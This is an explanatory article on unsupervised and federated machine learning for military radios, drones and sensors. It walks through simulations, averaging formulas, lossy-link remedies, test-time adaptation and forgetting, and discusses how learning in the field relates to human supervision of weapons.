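# Unsupervised distributed machine learning in military systems and the risks of fielding it without human supervision

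## What does it mean for a military system to learn unsupervised?

In machine learning, a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some military researchers want to move this learning from data centres to machines in the field. In unsupervised distributed machine learning, drones, vehicles, radios and sensors would train a shared model, each using data it collects, without a person labelling the data or the machines sending it to a central site. Advocates hope this will let forces adapt quickly to an enemy who keeps changing tactics, while critics fear that the machines' behaviour will drift when nobody is in a position to notice.

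In machine learning, "unsupervised" describes the training data. When the machine is a weapon, most people misread the word to mean that nobody is in charge of it.

*Hierarchical Federated Learning for Unsupervised Waveform Classification over Tactical MANETs* (Thornton and Jakubisin, 2026) simulates sixteen radios moving around a square 2.5 kilometres on a side, at speeds between those of a slow walk and a light vehicle. (A MANET, or mobile ad-hoc network, is a set of radios that relay for one another without masts or base stations.) Each radio receives short samples of two kinds of signal, one typical of radars and the other of communications equipment, without labels to distinguish them. In every ten-second round, the radios train their models on the signals they have received and share the changes to the models, but not the recordings. After eighty rounds, or a little over thirteen minutes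 of simulated time, the shared model can sort the signals into two groups, though imperfectly. A central server names the groups using a small reference set. The simulation ran on one workstation and used synthetic signals.

### Labels, and how to do without them

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training adjusts those values until the function does well on some score. In supervised learning, a person labels every example with the right answer, such as "radar" or "school bus", and the score measures how closely the model's answers match the labels. AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, learned this way to sort 1.2 million pictures into 1,000 classes.

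The US Army had trouble copying that success. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Future Army Applications*, a 2018 survey by Fossaceca and Young of the Army's Research Laboratory, explains why. The Army collects plenty of data but seldom has labels for it. Labelling takes experts a long time, and they make mistakes and disagree about some images. No training set could represent every place where the Army might have to fight. Fossaceca and Young pictured a 2050 battlefield of scattered teams of people and robots, with algorithms running across many weak processors on unreliable links and little or no access to cloud computing. Their survey already contains most of the elements of today's proposals, but it also warns that the unsupervised methods available at the time were "not sufficiently robust to handle militarily relevant situations".

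Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabeled data, usually by clustering, or grouping similar examples. Self-supervised learning is a version of it in which the training targets come from the data. Thornton and Jakubisin's radios, for example, learn to reconstruct signals from noisy versions. An encoder, f, compresses a segment of noisy signal, x̃, to 64 numbers, from which a decoder, g, estimates the noise-free signal, x. Training minimizes the average squared error of the reconstruction, ‖g(f(x̃)) − x‖². To keep this error low, the 64 numbers have to represent the shape of the signal and leave out the noise. The simulator had the clean signal because it had added the noise. A radio in the field would have no clean copy and would have to add further noise to whatever it received.

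Another exercise is contrastive learning. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Equivalent Contrastive Learning for Radio Signal Recognition*, represent each radio signal in four equivalent forms, for instance as a pattern over time and as a mix of frequencies, and train the model to recognise that they belong together. Engineers can then train the model further on a particular recognition task, usually with labels, though far fewer than fully supervised training would need.

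### Learning without labels, operating without people

Human supervision, as distinct from supervised learning, is a person's ability to understand, direct and stop a system while it is in use. Fossaceca and Young listed the dependence on labels and the robots' need for constant human attention as separate gaps in the technology. They were right to separate them, because closing one gap does nothing to close the other.

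A system can learn from unlabelled data while people remain in charge. In *Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning*, Trotter, Eren and colleagues (2026) ran a grouping algorithm over three hours of unlabelled radar data, and specialists then decided what each group was. The Israeli Harpy drone is the reverse case. From the early 1990s it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. That job doesn't require learning from unlabelled data, because people had decided beforehand what the drone would target.

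The simulated radios learn without labels or human involvement throughout the eighty rounds, and even elect which of them will do the combining. By contrast, Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to get through its drone video, initially put effort into labelling data and produced intelligence for people to use.

Specialists themselves blur the distinction between preparing a system's data and supervising its operation. In *Scaling distributed artificial intelligence/machine learning for decision dominance in all-domain operations*, Shaneman, George and Busart (2022) want to overcome centralised AI's dependence on "human supervision", by which they mean people gathering and preparing data. A hasty reader could think they were proposing to remove the operator.

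### Groups are not meanings

Unsupervised Semantic Scene Labeling, an Army algorithm from the 2018 survey, shows what a system can and can't learn without labels. Given video containing four traffic cones, it put all four in one class, which improved on an older method that had treated each cone as a separate object. But the "label" was a purple tint on the screen, and nothing in the algorithm connected that tint with roadworks or slowing down.

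The same gap appears in Trotter and colleagues' radar work, which is worth following step by step because the data are real. They came from the ALTAIR radar on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, in 2,727 samples of four seconds each. The algorithm arranges them in a table, X, with a column for every sample, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ WH

The table W holds k recurring patterns, and the table H records how strongly each pattern shows up in each sample. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so every sample is a sum of patterns. Choosing k is difficult because too few patterns blur different things together and too many start to describe noise. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation for each candidate k on many slightly altered copies of the data. It keeps the largest k whose patterns stay stable under these changes and still improve the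 fit. It then assigns each sample to the group whose pattern is strongest in it.

That procedure does not label anything as a satellite. Trotter and colleagues write that the method "does not by itself assign operational meaning to each component". Specialists have to look at typical samples from each group, with their timing and radio signatures, and decide whether the samples show a satellite pass, ordinary background or something else. Their answers become labels for a conventional supervised classifier, which sorts new data. From then on, the specialists' decision about a group applies to everything the classifier puts in it, including objects unlike any they inspected.

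The groups a model finds may also not be the ones anybody wanted. Thornton and Jakubisin told their clustering step to look for exactly two groups, a hint that a radio facing unknown transmitters would not have. The groups still matched the true signal types only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When they gave a simple classifier some labels, it separated the same encoded signals with 95.6 percent accuracy, so the model had captured the difference but grouping without labels missed much of it. A model trained on pooled data in one place did better on the labelled test, at 99.3 percent, and worse on the grouping, at 0.45. In a preliminary trial with four signal types, two that differed only in a fine detail of their modulation could not be told apart reliably, so unsupervised learning may miss a distinction that matters greatly to a commander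 if it is very small in the data.

The label "hostile" is hard to assign through unsupervised learning alone. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues, 2025) deals with detecting unauthorised or hostile transmitters without knowing their signatures in advance. Such a detector can establish that a transmitter resembles no known transmitters, but this is true of both a new enemy jammer and an ally's new radio. Classifying the transmitter as hostile requires a further fact or a rule. An analyst may supply it on the spot, or a programmer may have written "treat unknown emitters as hostile" months earlier. That rule is still a human decision, but the programmer made it without seeing the case.

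The problem is worse with people. Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, points out in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, all in the same posture. Ramos concludes that lethal decisions in close ground combat should stay with a person. That conclusion draws on a 2009 firefight in which the radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, it hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The episode is good evidence that meaning is hard to infer from sensor data, but it gives less support to the idea that people infer it well. Ramos grants that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have helped.

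### Four steps from frozen to learning in action

Once somebody has named a group, the name holds only as long as the group keeps the same contents. How often the model changes therefore matters as much as how it first learned. Systems fall roughly into four steps:

1. A frozen model. Its learned values do not change once it is deployed. Thornton and Jakubisin describe this as the usual state of machine learning in military radio networks: engineers train a classifier on curated data and field it as it is.
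2. A model that engineers retrain between missions. They bring recordings home, train a new version, test it if they have time, and install it. In use, each version is frozen.
3. A fleet that shares updates between missions. Each machine works out changes to its own model from what it met, and the fleet combines them afterwards. Federated learning, in which machines exchange such changes and keep their raw data, is the main technique.
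4. A fleet that learns during a mission, as the sixteen simulated radios do.

The last two steps count as field learning because the deployed machines change their own models, whereas in the first two only engineers change them. With each step along the scale, a person has less time to examine a model before anyone relies on it. Between missions that might be days, but in the simulation a new version arrives every ten seconds. This is a problem for weapons because the Pentagon requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

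Whether a system needs labels also doesn't determine where it falls on the scale. Fossaceca and Young describe an algorithm called POLK that learns while in use, one example at a time, yet its supervised form needs labels. On a standard test of handwritten digits, POLK made errors on 4.5 percent of cases, against 1.5 percent for a method that trained on all the data at once. But POLK stored only about 450 examples, while the other method needed more than 15,000. On a small machine with no link to a data centre, the savings in storage might well justify the extra errors.

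### Who selects the target

How much a system learns in the field is one axis. How much freedom it has to choose what to attack is another, and public argument about "autonomous weapons" is nearly always about that one. The usual vocabulary describes where a person stands in relation to a loop of decisions. The Congressional Research Service sets out the Pentagon's versions, from a directive last revised in January 2023, which a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update:

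- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. This is an autonomous weapon system in the full sense.

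These categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is, so the same machine can move between them. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But in 2023 its chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which, as Just Security notes, puts a human in the loop. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose and strike targets with no operator involved. The terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" do not specify whether either drone's model is frozen or changing.

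*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that autonomy now also lies in the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. On that view, the weapon may be the wrong place to look for autonomy, and an unarmed network of listening radios could matter a good deal if its groups feed a target list.

Any position on one axis can go with any position on the other. A weapon that nobody can recall can use a frozen model. A fleet can also relearn its categories every few seconds while an operator approves every shot. In that case, the group labelled "hostile radar" may contain different things from when the operator last approved a shot at one.

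## How do scattered machines train one model without labels?

A fleet can relearn its categories every few seconds because its machines keep rebuilding the model that defines those categories. Each rebuild is called a round. Federated averaging, the standard way of combining the machines' changes, dates from 2017.

### One round, step by step

The sixteen simulated radios of Thornton and Jakubisin go through the whole cycle every ten seconds:

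1. The radios move, and the simulator works out which pairs can still reach each other. The radio with the most usable links becomes the server for that round. The four best-connected radios become relays, and every other radio reports to the nearest relay.
2. Each radio trains its copy of the model on 512 short segments of signal, in batches of 64. That makes eight small corrections to the model's values.
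3. The radio subtracts the old shared model from its newly trained copy. What remains is the change, Δ.
4. It compresses the change by rounding. If the largest change in a block of values is 0.127, for example, it rounds every change in the block to the nearest 0.001. Each number then takes 8 bits instead of 32, so the message shrinks to about a quarter of its size.
5. It sends the change to its relay, through other radios if necessary. If the message fails to arrive, that radio contributes nothing to the round.
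6. The relay averages the changes that did arrive, compresses the result again and forwards it to the server. If this second message fails, the work of the relay's whole cluster disappears with it.
7. The server adds the combined change to the shared model, and the radios begin the next round from there. A change that took the longest route arrives a round late, and the server adds it then.

Thornton and Jakubisin simulate the loss of messages sent to the server but describe no loss of messages sent back, so every radio starts each round with the latest shared model. A real network would also lose some messages from the server.

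### Training targets without labels

The score in step 2 is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the rebuilt signal and the clean one, which a radio can calculate without a label identifying the signal. The encoder and decoder that rebuild the signal form an autoencoder. Each segment contains 128 samples of two numbers each, and the encoder compresses these 256 numbers into 64.

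The radios add noise first so that a model can't eliminate the error by copying its input. For example, if two neighbouring values in the clean signal are 1.0 and −1.0, noise might turn them into 1.3 and −0.8. A model that copied its input would then have an error of 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. A model that had learned that the signal swings evenly between opposite values might rebuild 1.05 and −1.05, with an error of 0.005. Training adjusts every value in the model in the direction that lowers the error, so it favours the second model. But the error doesn't measure whether the model can tell radars from communications equipment, so the model will separate the two only as far as doing so helps it rebuild signals.

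Contrastive learning replaces rebuilding with comparison. Akram, Chen and Vikalo (2025), in *Federated Self-Supervised Modulation Classification under Non-IID and Imbalanced Data*, train a shared encoder, f, by minimising

L = −log σ(f(x)·f(x⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(−f(x)·f(xₖ⁻))

x is a stretch of a radio recording, x⁺ is another stretch of the same recording, and each xₖ⁻ comes from a different recording. The product f(x)·f(x⁺) is large when the encoder represents the two stretches similarly, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the representations of stretches from the same recording move closer together and those from different recordings move apart. This works well if different recordings usually contain different kinds of signal. On a machine that receives almost nothing but radar signals, most of the other recordings will also contain radar, and training will push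 their representations apart even though the signals are of the same kind.

After the shared training, each machine in this scheme fits a small classifier to a few labelled signals of its own. On synthetic data, Akram and colleagues' method was more accurate after ten rounds of communication than federated methods that used labels throughout were after 1,000. Each round required more computing on each machine, which is probably worthwhile where radio time is scarce. However, Thornton and Jakubisin point out that the method assumes every update arrives.

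Clustering is the simplest alternative. A machine can group its raw data around a few centres and share only those centres, without training a neural network. But two recordings of the same transmitter can look far apart if they start at different moments.

### Combining the changes

Federated averaging weights each machine's change by the number of samples behind it:

w_new = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Δᵢ

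In this formula, w is one of the model's values, Δᵢ is the change that machine i calculated for it, nᵢ is the number of samples on machine i, and n is the total number of samples. The server repeats the sum for every value in the model.

Take three drones with 100, 100 and 800 samples, whose training produces changes of +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1. The weighted average is

(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.4) + (0.8 × −0.1) = −0.02

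The value goes down even though two of the three drones computed an increase, because the third drone has four-fifths of the data.

That answer is right if every sample is equally useful, but bad if the third drone spent the afternoon filming the same empty road while the other two met a new kind of vehicle, because the formula includes the number of samples but not how much they differ. Ignoring the sample counts would give +0.17, but then a drone with a single frame would count as much as a drone with 800.

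### Machines that have seen different things

Military researchers worried early on about uneven data of this kind. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), work funded by the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence, considers allies who want a common model. They could pool their data, or keep it at home and exchange models. Exchanging models suits allies who do not want to reveal details of the equipment that collected the data. But partners may have very different amounts of data, and one may have no examples of something another sees daily.

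Verma and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small curve-fitting exercise. Three sites measure the same electronic component under different conditions, and each finds a different relationship between, say, voltage and current. Simply averaging the three models gives a curve that fits the component badly. Two remedies did reasonably well. In the first, the sites exchange a few samples, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping data local. In the second, the system works out the range of conditions that each site's data cover and averages models only where those ranges overlap. Three sites might then end up with five models and a set of rules for choosing among them for each new input. The second remedy needs data with clear ranges, so it suits tables of measurements better than raw images.

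The paper also covers partners who cannot synchronize their training. Partners who can coordinate average their models after every small batch of data. The others train on all their data first, and the system then averages the finished models in turn over several rounds. Apart from the curve fitting, the paper proposes a design but does not test it.

George and Gurram (2019), two researchers connected with the US Army's research laboratory, got a much more encouraging result. In *Distributed Deep Learning with Event-Triggered Communication*, they connected ten simulated agents in a ring, with no server. Each agent trained its own network on labelled images of handwritten digits and exchanged models only with its two neighbours. In the hardest version, each agent had images of just one digit. After training, all ten agents recognised all ten digits with 98.1 to 98.5 percent accuracy, compared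 with 98.6 percent for a single network trained on all the data.

That result is impressive, but two features of the experiment make it a poor guide to a fleet without labels. First, the labels gave the agents a common reference, since "seven" meant the same thing at every point in the ring. Second, the agents communicated constantly, so no copy had time to drift far from the others. For the first four passes through the data they exchanged complete models after every correction, and over the whole run each agent broadcast its model about 72,000 times, compared with eighty exchanges for Thornton and Jakubisin's radios.

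More recent work tries to preserve differences between machines that averaging would remove. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues, 2026) simulates forty drones over a city, a village, a forest and a lake. Averaging all their models into one can dilute what the drones over the forest have learned about forests, so the drones share the main body of the model but keep a separate final layer for each terrain. Each drone picks a layer by comparing its current sensor data with the typical pattern for each terrain, and blends two layers when the match is unclear.

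Mahmood and colleagues also change how the central server averages the models. It weights each value by how strongly a group's predictions depend on it instead of by the number of samples. If the three drones in the example above had importance scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the value in question, the combined change would be +0.26 instead of −0.02, and the 800 frames of empty road would have little effect. In the simulation, the whole design was more accurate than the alternatives when drones crossed from one terrain to another, but the drones had a map of the terrain zones in advance and the "images" were lists of 24 numbers. Calculating importance this way also requires labelled data, so an unsupervised version would need another way to tell which values matter.

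### Sending less

George and Gurram's main aim was to reduce radio traffic. Each agent in their ring remembers the last version of its model that it broadcast, ŵᵢ, and compares it with the current version, wᵢ. It broadcasts again only when

‖wᵢ − ŵᵢ‖₁ ≥ v₀αₖ

The left side adds up how far all the model's values have moved since the last broadcast. The right side is a threshold that shrinks as training goes on and the corrections get smaller. With the experiment's settings, the average value had to move by about 0.02 to trigger another broadcast at the start of training, and by about 0.006 at the end.

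When each agent had a random mix of digits, this rule cut the broadcasts per agent by 74 percent, from 240,000 to about 61,700. When each agent had only one digit, the reduction was 67 percent. In both cases, accuracy was roughly half a percentage point lower than with broadcasting every time. When Route Fifty, a news site for government officials, covered the work in February 2020, tests on larger military datasets were still to come.

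The rule does not depend on labels, so an unsupervised fleet could use it, but it assumes that messages get through. If an agent receives nothing from a neighbour, it keeps using the last model it received from that neighbour. It cannot tell whether the neighbour had no update to send or the message was lost.

In another line of Army work, researchers compressed the data instead of the model. A coreset is a small set of weighted examples that stands in for a much larger dataset. A camera that has recorded 5,000 nearly identical frames of a road could send one typical frame with a weight of 5,000. *Robust Coreset Construction for Distributed Machine Learning* (2019) shows that cluster centres make good summaries for many learning tasks, with or without labels, so a machine doesn't have to prepare a new summary for each model. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Machine learning algorithms promise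 better situational awareness* (2020), Ting He, one of the researchers, says the method reduced the data transferred for a neural network by over 99 percent, with an 8 percent loss of accuracy.

Whether the errors are acceptable depends on where they fall. A summary made of cluster centres represents common data well, but a single frame of something new can be merged into the nearest centre and lost. A coreset also looks like data, and Verma and colleagues list it as a way of sharing data, so an ally who refuses to hand over recordings may refuse to hand over a coreset too.

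Slow links alone seem manageable. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), capping each machine's connection at 600 kilobits per second, far below ordinary home broadband, increased the training time of a drone's object detector from 2 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes and barely affected its performance. *Surviving the Edge* (Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem on very poor networks: federated learning's long silences and sudden bursts of traffic clash with the way standard internet software manages connections. Adjusting three settings in that software made training much faster when delays were extreme. But someone has to know to adjust them, and the fault is outside the learning system.

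### When links fail

In a centralized setup, every machine sends its updates to one server and gets the same model back. This makes the server a single point of failure. *HEAL* (2026) notes that if the server crashes, there can be no new shared model. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) adds that an attacker who takes over the server could corrupt the model for every machine.

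Losing one ordinary message can reverse an update. If the third drone's report in the earlier example goes missing, the server averages the other two and raises the value by 0.3 instead of lowering it by 0.02. The next round may correct this, but a machine that is often out of contact will be repeatedly underrepresented.

Relays shorten the distance that most messages travel, and they can do this without changing the result. Suppose a relay averages the first two drones' changes and sends the server the average, +0.3, and the number of samples behind it, 200. The server combines this with the third drone's −0.1 and gets −0.02, as before. But if the relay's message fails, the server loses both drones' changes at once, and the value falls by 0.1 instead of 0.02.

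A peer-to-peer scheme, often called gossip learning, has no server. Each machine averages its model with those of its neighbours, and information spreads through the network over several exchanges. No machine is indispensable, but the machines no longer hold identical models, and the traffic depends on how many neighbours each one has. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) compared gossip with a server-based scheme on medical images. Gossip around a ring needed the same traffic as a server, while gossip between all pairs needed far more. The comparison did not include failed machines or dropped links. *HEAL* rates standard gossip learning, in which each machine's neighbours are fixed, as no more resilient to faults than the server version, so removing the server isn't enough to make a network robust.

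Peer-to-peer averaging can go wrong when models arrive incomplete. A sender breaks its model into packets, and when time is short the receiver cannot keep asking for the missing ones. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2026) studies this problem. Its main simulation has twenty machines, each with about four neighbours, communicating over links that lose between 10 and 50 percent of packets.

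Discarding incomplete models does not work under these conditions. With a tenth of packets missing, even a model of only 100 packets would arrive whole about three times in 100,000 attempts. The machines that followed this rule learned only from their own data and recognised 30 percent of handwritten characters. A machine can instead fill the gaps with its own values, but that reduces the influence of neighbours with bad links. If half the packets arrive, the neighbour's model shifts the average only half as far as it should.

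Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya correct for packet loss by dividing each neighbour's weight by the estimated delivery rate of its link, so a neighbour whose link delivers half its packets gets double the weight. They also give older updates less weight. As losses rose from 10 to 50 percent, accuracy fell only from 74.9 to 73.2 percent, while the next-best method's fell from 72.0 to 67.3 percent. The correction could be valuable in battle, where the machines with the worst links may well be those closest to the enemy.

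After a longer outage, a device returns with an outdated model. *Discount Yourself* (Wang, Xiao and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that when a device reconnects, the most outdated model within reach is usually its own, as it was in 85 to 93 percent of reconnections in records of real smartphone use. With no server to download the latest model from, the device has to catch up by averaging its model with its neighbours' models, and in the same round the neighbours average its old model into theirs.

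Wang and colleagues prove that if a returning device gives its own model at least as much weight as each neighbour's, the error grows without limit as the outage gets longer. The remedy is to shrink a model's weight by a fixed factor for every round it lags behind the freshest one. If the factor is one half, a device that has missed five rounds and has two up-to-date neighbours gives its own model a weight of 1.5 percent, instead of the one-third it would get under plain averaging. On standard image tests, the best version of this rule raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over plain averaging and recovered 56 to 60 percent of the accuracy lost to the outages.

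That solution may not suit military networks as well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a device that is offline also stops training. A drone that has lost its radio link would keep collecting data, and its model might contain the only record of what it met while it was cut off. Discounting that model heavily would lose that record. Both studies also used labelled images, so they show how averaging behaves on bad links but not how well unlabelled training would work on them.

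### What the sixteen radios learned

Thornton and Jakubisin's simulation, whose development Boeing funded, combines unlabelled training with bad links. They compared four arrangements. In the first, the radios used relays as described above. In the second, other radios forwarded each radio's change to the server without averaging it. The third had perfect links, and the fourth trained one model on pooled data. The radios received different mixtures of the two signal types, and some had noisier reception than others.

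The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs of eighty rounds each. The grouping score ranges from 0 to 1, and the accuracy is for the simple classifier trained afterwards with labels.

| Arrangement | Updates lost per round | Grouping score | Accuracy with labels | Data sent (gigabits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | 21% | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 95.6% ± 1.5 | 3.77 |
| Direct to server | 34% | 0.53 ± 0.10 | 93.2% ± 5.1 | 4.51 |
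| Perfect links | 0% | 0.53 ± 0.10 | 94.0% ± 2.1 | 3.61 |
| Pooled data | not applicable | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 99.3% ± 0.3 | not given |

Losing a fifth or a third of the updates did little harm on average. Although a typical link was down about half the time, the radios learned nearly as much as they did with perfect communication. Most of the accuracy gap between the radios and the pooled model remained with perfect links, so Thornton and Jakubisin attribute it to uneven data rather than the radio channel.

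Relays that lose a fifth of the updates scored higher on average than perfect links. It would be odd if they really worked better, and with only five runs and a spread of 0.10, a difference of 0.05 could easily be luck. The difference in consistency is more striking, since the grouping score stayed between 0.54 and 0.61 in every run with relays but ranged from about 0.35 to 0.63 in the second and third arrangements. Thornton and Jakubisin credit the relays for this consistency but do not explain how averaging in two stages would produce it.

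The spread matters because a unit in the field would get one run, not the average of five. Its radios might end up with fairly good groups or poor ones, and the unit would need labels to calculate the score that shows which.

The relays reduced the number of bits the radios tried to send by 16 percent on average, and by between 13.8 and 18.4 percent in individual runs. The remaining 3.77 gigabits, spread over 800 seconds of simulated time, is about 4.7 megabits per second across the network, which is still considerable for a model that distinguishes two kinds of signal.

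Thornton and Jakubisin also tried a larger area in which links were down about three-quarters of the time. They wanted to see whether relays would become a liability, since one failed message from a relay loses a whole cluster's updates. With relays, 51 percent of updates were lost, compared with 56 percent for direct routing, and the models were at least as good. But this was a single run, and they say it does not rule the problem out. They suggest that a relay could keep an undelivered average and try sending it again in the next round.

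The simulation leaves out interference between the radios, which would affect the relays most because traffic converges there. The two signal types are also very different. A new enemy transmitter, the case that makes unsupervised learning attractive, would not be in the labelled reference set that the server uses to name the groups.

### Learning how to run the network

The same averaging can combine models that choose actions. Ray (2025), in *EdgeAgentX*, proposes a system in which military radios learn how to pass messages on. Each radio observes such things as its battery level, its queue of waiting messages and the quality of its links. It then chooses, for instance, which neighbour to send a packet through, or which frequency and power to use. Training is by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its actions earn a higher reward. The reward for the whole network is

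R = α · throughput − β · latency − γ · packet loss

where latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and the designer picks α, β and γ. No one has to label any examples, but someone does have to decide what the network is for. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a call for medical help from a routine position report.

Each radio has two networks: an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the critic uses the situation and actions of all the radios, so that each actor can learn to coordinate with the others. After training, the actor uses only what its own radio observes. The radios periodically send their models to a local server, at battalion level for example, which combines them and forwards the result to a central server. Another layer screens the updates for enemy tampering. The central server takes an average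 that isn't weighted by sample count, which would give the three drones in the earlier example +0.17.

Ray tested the design on twenty simulated radios moving around a square five kilometres on a side, with a command post as the server. Messages took about 25 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 40 when each radio learned alone and 30 when the radios shared models but did not learn to coordinate. With a single controller that could see the whole network, they took 20. The radios also began to take turns transmitting, a small and helpful emergent behaviour that nobody had programmed.

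Performance levelled off after about 150 training episodes, half as many as the radios needed when they learned alone. Each episode lasts 100 simulated seconds, so training still takes more than four hours of simulated time. Radios that learned in the field would handle real messages badly during that period. Ray does not report how much the results varied across the five runs, or how much traffic is needed to send every critic information about what all the other radios are doing. That traffic could be substantial on the sort of network the system is meant to relieve. Ray left tests on real radios for later.

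## How does a machine keep learning after it is deployed?

Averaging can spread what one machine has learned to the rest of a fleet, but each machine must first learn something useful without losing the skills it started with. Even a single robot with no network faces both problems.

### Why a frozen model gets worse

Suppose a drone's classifier has learned a boundary between images of trucks and images of tanks from photographs taken in summer. Snow changes the brightness and outline of both vehicles, so some trucks now fall on the tank side. The model hasn't changed, but it makes more mistakes. *Tent* (2020), a paper on adapting image classifiers during use, measured this kind of distribution shift by corrupting standard test pictures. Heavier corruption made the model's errors larger and its predictions less certain.

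Robots can perform much worse when conditions differ from their training data. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a standard frozen policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions but no longer learns, on ten missions such as sweeping for bombs and surveying blast damage. The policy scored 52.8 percent at first, but 16.4 percent after viewpoints, lighting and the positions of objects had moved away from the training data. Skylark Labs, a company developing an alternative to such policies, led the work.

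Engineers usually update a deployed model by retraining it, but this means taking the system offline, and DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called the process long and arduous. Sometimes the data cannot reach the engineers at all. *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* (Wu and Huang, 2026) considers the extreme case of rovers on Mars. Today, people on Earth label a rover's images, train a model on them and send it back. A whole fleet would collect far more images than the link to Earth could carry. A server on Mars wouldn't help much, because the links between rovers have about the same bandwidth as the link to Earth. Jamming would limit a military network in much the same way.

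### Adjusting the model on unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation lets a model change in response to the inputs it is classifying, without labels. Its standard objective, according to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), is entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its prediction over the possible classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives class c. If the drone's classifier gives a vehicle a 0.7 chance of being a truck and a 0.3 chance of being a tank, the entropy is 0.61. At 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.33. For two classes, entropy is highest at an even split, where it is 0.69.

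Adaptation then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model classifies a batch of new images.
2. The software calculates the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It works out which small changes to the model would lower that average, and makes them. *Tent* restricts the changes to two sets of values, which rescale and shift the signals inside the network.
4. The adjusted model classifies the next batch.

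This can work because many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. If snow has cut the probability a model assigns to a truck from 0.95 to 0.7, raising it again reverses some of the snow's effect. In *Tent*'s experiments, adaptation reduced errors as well as entropy, both on corrupted photographs and when models trained on simulated scenes were applied to real ones.

But the formula has no term for the correct answer. With two classes, lowering the entropy always raises whichever probability is already above one half. If the vehicle is a tank, the same update can raise the probability of "truck" from 0.7 to 0.9 and make the mistake harder to notice.

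A model that keeps adapting to lower its entropy can end up putting every input in the same class, because always answering "truck" with complete confidence gives zero entropy. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) counters this by adding a second term to the score that pulls the overall mix of predictions towards an expected mix, such as half trucks and half tanks. This helps if somebody knows what mix to expect. A drone following a supply convoy might see only trucks, and the extra term would then push some of its predictions towards "tank".

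Another safeguard is to learn only from fairly confident predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a method called EATA that updates the model only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the 0.9 prediction would trigger an update and the 0.7 prediction would not. The reason, according to *WISE-ATTA*, is that uncertain predictions produce noisy, unstable updates. However, the model then learns least from the inputs it is least certain about. Entropy minimisation also cannot add a class, so the model will still classify a vehicle that is neither a truck nor a tank as one or the other.

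### Protecting old skills

Learning a new class or task can also ruin a neural network's existing skills, because it changes the same values that store them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with a single value, w, shows why it happens. Suppose the error on an old task is (w − 2)² and the error on a new task is (w − 6)². Training on the new task alone moves w from 2 to 6, and the old task's error rises from 0 to 16. One remedy, replay, mixes stored examples of the old task into the training and minimises

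new error + λ × old error

With λ = 1, w settles at 4 and both errors are 4. With λ = 3, w settles at 3, the old error is 1 and the new error is 9. Real networks have millions of values, and a better compromise is often possible, but someone still has to choose λ. Other remedies penalise changes to the values that matter most to old tasks, or reserve separate values for each task.

Backward transfer measures how learning a new task affects an old one. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, define it as a ratio:

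BT = P_after / P_before

If a model recognised 80 percent of tanks before it learned about boats and 72 percent afterwards, its backward transfer is 72/80, or 0.9. Other papers, including *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020), use the difference, here −8 percentage points. A positive difference would mean learning about boats had made the model better at recognising tanks.

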